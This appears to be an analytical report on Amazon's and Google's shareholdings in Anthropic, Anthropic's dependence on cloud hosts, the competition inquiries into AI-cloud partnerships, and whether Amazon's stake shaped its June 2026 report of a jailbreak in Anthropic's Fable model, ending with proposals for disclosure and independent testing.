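Amazon and Google cannot vote their shares in Anthropic, but each stake is worth more than Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was when Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract in October 2025. Both companies also sell Claude, rent computing power to Anthropic and market their own competing models. Amazon therefore had financial reasons both to protect Anthropic and to hurt it when Amazon told the US government about a weakness in Fable in June 2026.

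### What each cloud has at stake

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the two cloud companies' positions, based mostly on Anthropic's final prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company's finances and risks.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Money invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion, including $10 billion at the listing |
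| Share of Anthropic after the listing | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Computing that Anthropic must buy | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Rival models of its own | Nova | Gemini |

Amazon's exposure to Anthropic is larger than its current shareholding. It made much of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a set price, and it has converted only some of them. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), the early notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, so a dollar lent at the lower price was worth almost $40 by the listing. Converting the remaining notes would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, worth about $289 billion at the listing price.

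These gains also appear in Amazon's accounts. Between January and September 2026, its stakes in private companies gained $62.9 billion, and Lichtenberg attributes most of that to Anthropic. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that in one quarter Amazon earned more from its Anthropic investment than from its whole advertising business.

Google's contract limits its stake in Anthropic. But if Google's purchase at the listing had taken it past that limit, Google could have put the excess into another note, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains. The contract therefore limits Google's ownership of Anthropic more than how much money it can invest in the company.

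Microsoft, a smaller investor, announced a $5 billion investment in late 2025 and joined six other companies in buying $26 billion of shares privately at the listing price. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, leaving $6 billion for Microsoft and four chip companies. According to Rijo, Anthropic's computing commitments to the three clouds total at least $269 billion, which implies roughly $38 billion for Microsoft.

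Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic don't give them ordinary voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally chooses a majority of the directors. Amazon could not vote out a chief executive it considered reckless or too cautious. However, Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023 showed that a cloud provider can influence a developer without voting power.

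### Anthropic's dependence on the clouds

Anthropic's prospectus partly shows how much use of Claude runs through hosts, which market-share figures do not show for frontier models in general. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. These sales probably include services that Anthropic runs itself and a cloud provider only bills for. The 44% therefore measures the share of revenue that hosts can cut off and does not indicate how much text they can read.

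Anthropic's revenue over those nine months was about $33 billion, the sum of Rijo's figure for the first half and the $16.8 billion for the third quarter in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If a host that handles half of the marketplace sales delisted Claude, and a third of its customers did not move to another seller, Anthropic would lose about 7% of its revenue, or $3.2 billion a year. Anthropic could survive that loss, but it is nearly 100 times larger than the one in the earlier example of Grok on Azure.

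The hosts also bill the customers, take a fee and pass the rest on to Anthropic. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, puts the fee at about 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales in 2025. At the end of that year, Amazon and Google were due to collect 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

The fee may have risen since then. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's payments to these partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That increase alone is more than a third of Anthropic's likely cloud sales for the period, so either the hosts' rates rose sharply or the payments cover more than marketplace fees. Either way, a host that suspends Claude gives up substantial income.

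Computing is probably the stronger source of influence. Anthropic must pay Amazon an average of $11 billion a year and Google more than $16 billion, "regardless of actual usage", so it cannot respond to bad treatment by taking that business elsewhere. It warned investors that the cloud providers might give priority to their own needs or to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon has invested in OpenAI. When chips are scarce, a cloud provider could hold back a developer by delaying extra capacity, and outsiders would have trouble telling this from an ordinary shortage.

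Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It called the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies list many risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that any host has abused its position. But Anthropic knows its contracts better than outsiders do, and it did not claim that they resolve these conflicts.

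### What competition authorities found

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to answer questions about their partnerships. The FTC used a power to study markets that does not require a suspected offence. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They had to conceal trade secrets, so many findings concern "at least one" unnamed partnership, and readers often cannot tell whether it is Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

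At least one cloud provider's executives could advise the developer, and at least one developer had to give its cloud provider advance notice of important decisions. The staff found that companies used these rights to varying degrees, but did not find that any cloud provider controlled a developer's daily work.

At least one contract also required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those it sold directly, and barred it from releasing a new model through its own service first. The FTC treated this as a commercial issue, but it could also matter for safety. It would stop a cautious developer that wanted to sell a new model only on its own service for, say, a month, where it can read the traffic and withdraw the model itself. It is not publicly known whether any of Anthropic's current contracts contain such a term.

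Depending on the deal, cloud providers could see their partners' model designs, training methods, revenue or customer numbers. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other. One provider described its partnership as a "bridge" intended to last until its own model became competitive. A cloud provider with access to its partner's model outputs planned to train its own models on them. The White House accused Moonshot of the same practice, although the cloud provider obtained the outputs through its partnership.

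Developers also had to spend much of the cloud providers' investment on those providers' services. Public reports at the time put Anthropic's commitments at a minimum of $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. Those commitments are now about 27 and 40 times as large, respectively. For most of the study, the staff had information only up to September 2024, so their account of the contracts shows what such deals can contain but is not a guide to the terms in force today.

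Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. It opened an investigation of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in August 2024 and another of Google's partnership with Anthropic that October. By January 2025 it had closed both investigations, according to the FTC staff. The European Commission had begun examining whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under merger law, and France's competition authority had opened an inquiry into generative AI that covered investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

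The US report did not lead directly to new rules. Two commissioners partly dissented from it (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025), and the law firm Troutman considered its significance under the Trump administration uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025). Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when the study began, told Axios in the week of Anthropic's listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

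### Why the inquiries left safety duties aside

The FTC examined what the partnerships meant for "competition and consumers". It asked about market shares, access to chips and rights over the developer's management. It also asked about decisions on new product releases, which could have included safety reviews, but the staff did not assess whether a cloud provider should test a model before selling it or report a dangerous one. Under merger law, which is narrower still, regulators examine whether one company has gained influence over another and whether customers will have less choice as a result.

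There was also no general US law requiring cloud providers to test the models they sold, so an inquiry could not have found that Amazon had neglected a legal duty to test because it owned shares in Anthropic.

Competition and safety officials may also disagree about contracts that give a cloud provider advance notice of a developer's releases. Advance notice worries competition officials because the provider can prepare a rival product, but safety officials might welcome it because the provider's researchers get time to look for weaknesses. If a competition authority forced a cloud provider to give up its access to a developer's unreleased models, it might remove one of the few outside checks on them.

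The FTC took up AI safety in October 2026, using its power over unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the agency demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC's earlier study of cloud companies' stakes in AI developers did not judge safety. The new investigation has started with the developers, but the agency has said it will send demands to more organisations, which could include companies that host the models.

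### Whether the stake explains Amazon's warning

An investor has a financial reason to overlook problems in the models it tests. In early June, Fortune (2026) put Amazon's holding in Anthropic at $74.2 billion, using Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion. That valuation had since reached $965 billion, which would make the holding worth roughly $190 billion if it rose in proportion. At that value, each 1% fall in Anthropic's valuation would have cost Amazon about $1.9 billion. Delisting Fable would also have cost Amazon sales on Bedrock.

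Amazon told the government about the jailbreak despite its large stake in Anthropic, so such a stake does not always keep an investor quiet. The case is weaker evidence of how investors usually behave. Amazon may not have expected a shutdown, especially if its chief executive, Andy Jassy, only mentioned the jailbreak during a call about something else. The known cases are also a biased sample, because the public would probably never hear about a host that found a weakness and kept quiet to protect its investment.

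A close relationship might instead help a host find problems early. The FTC study makes this plausible in general, since engineers who know a model's design have a better idea of where to look. But such a relationship explains little about the June 2026 jailbreak, because finding it apparently took no inside knowledge.

The evidence seems to weigh against the most damaging suspicion, that Amazon wanted to hurt a competitor. Customers who lost Fable on Bedrock could switch to Amazon's own Nova models or to those of OpenAI, in which Amazon had agreed to invest. But Amazon would have needed $1.9 billion of extra profit from those alternatives to make up for a 1% fall in Anthropic's value, and the shutdown lasted less than three weeks. Jassy was also reportedly worried about every developer's models, which would be an odd thing to say if he were trying to single out Anthropic.

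That arithmetic applies to Amazon as a whole. A manager whose bonus depends on Nova might gain from Anthropic's trouble even if shareholders lose, so rivalry could still have prompted the telephone call. Equally, a security researcher may have reported the weakness because it looked dangerous, and executives may have passed it on so that nobody could later accuse Amazon of hiding it.

The public record makes a calculated attack on Anthropic look unlikely, but it cannot rule out mixed motives. Four facts would help:

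- when Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and how long it waited before telling officials
- whether the government had asked Amazon to test Fable
- whether Amazon ran the same tests on Nova and OpenAI's models, and what it did with the results
- which Amazon teams chose the target and approved the report

In September 2026 Amazon called for rigorous testing of AI models. Its motive is unclear, because a host worried about attacks and a company hoping to slow its rivals could both make the same appeal. Publishing comparable test results for Nova and Claude would be more informative.

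### Keeping investment away from safety decisions

One remedy is to separate the people who make safety decisions from those who manage investments or build competing models. The hosts already have a pressing reason to do this, because the records that AWS and Google keep to monitor Fable would also be valuable training data for Nova or Gemini. A strict barrier would let investigators search the records for attacks without giving the hosts' model developers access to them.

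Outsiders would need to check that the barrier worked. FTC staff say one cloud provider publicly claimed that its investment decisions were separate from its negotiations over computing. But internal documents from several companies suggested that those companies saw the two as linked.

Separation would also slow some security work, because researchers who find a weakness in Claude may need to ask Nova's developers whether their model shares it. It would not have covered the June warning, since Jassy runs the whole company. Amazon could require a safety officer to make such reports, but officials would still take a call from its chief executive.

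Forcing the clouds to sell their shares would be more drastic. At the listing price, Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were worth $308 billion, almost four times the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in the largest share offering on record. A quick sale could depress the price and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. It would remove the clouds' reason to protect Anthropic, but they would still have a reason to hurt it because they would continue to sell Claude, rent out computers and offer rival models.

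### Disclosure and independent testing

A less burdensome option is to require a host that reports a dangerous model to disclose its stake in the developer, any competing models it sells, who asked for the tests and when it told the developer. Officials would then know which questions to ask. They could keep the technical details secret until the developer had fixed the problem.

Existing financial disclosures do not show the ties between Anthropic and its partners well. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings that year in the financial newsletter *Adding it Up*. It counted 18 ties, treating an investment and a supply contract with the same company as two, and found only four named in both sets of documents. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters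 to their investors, but a tie that is trivial to Amazon's shareholders may still matter to an official weighing evidence from Amazon.

A declared conflict could also lead officials to dismiss a correct warning. The best protection is for an independent laboratory to reproduce the jailbreak and try it on other companies' models, because the reporter's motive then matters much less. If this had happened in June, Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same would have been tested before the government acted, instead of 18 days after the shutdown.

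Finding an independent tester is difficult. The large clouds and the leading chip company all own shares in Anthropic. Government testers have no shares, but the administration was fighting Anthropic in court in June 2026, so Anthropic could reasonably have doubted their neutrality too. A laboratory outside both groups would need early access to models, strong security and permission from several developers to attack their models. It would have a conflict of interest if it took fees from the companies it tests, and public funding could expose it to political pressure.

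Anthropic appears willing to accept part of this. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a commitment to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. These evaluators could examine a model before release, but they would not see how AWS handles suspicious traffic on Bedrock unless AWS also let them in.

Independent testers can assess only the weaknesses they find or are told about. To stop hosts from withholding what they know, a government could require them to report serious jailbreaks in any model they sell, including their own, to a single office under a single standard. Amazon would then have less freedom to protect Anthropic or to single it out. As with Egan and Heim's scheme, hosts that feared penalties would probably report too much. The office would need enough staff to sort the reports and a severity scale that lets hosts leave out trivial jailbreaks.
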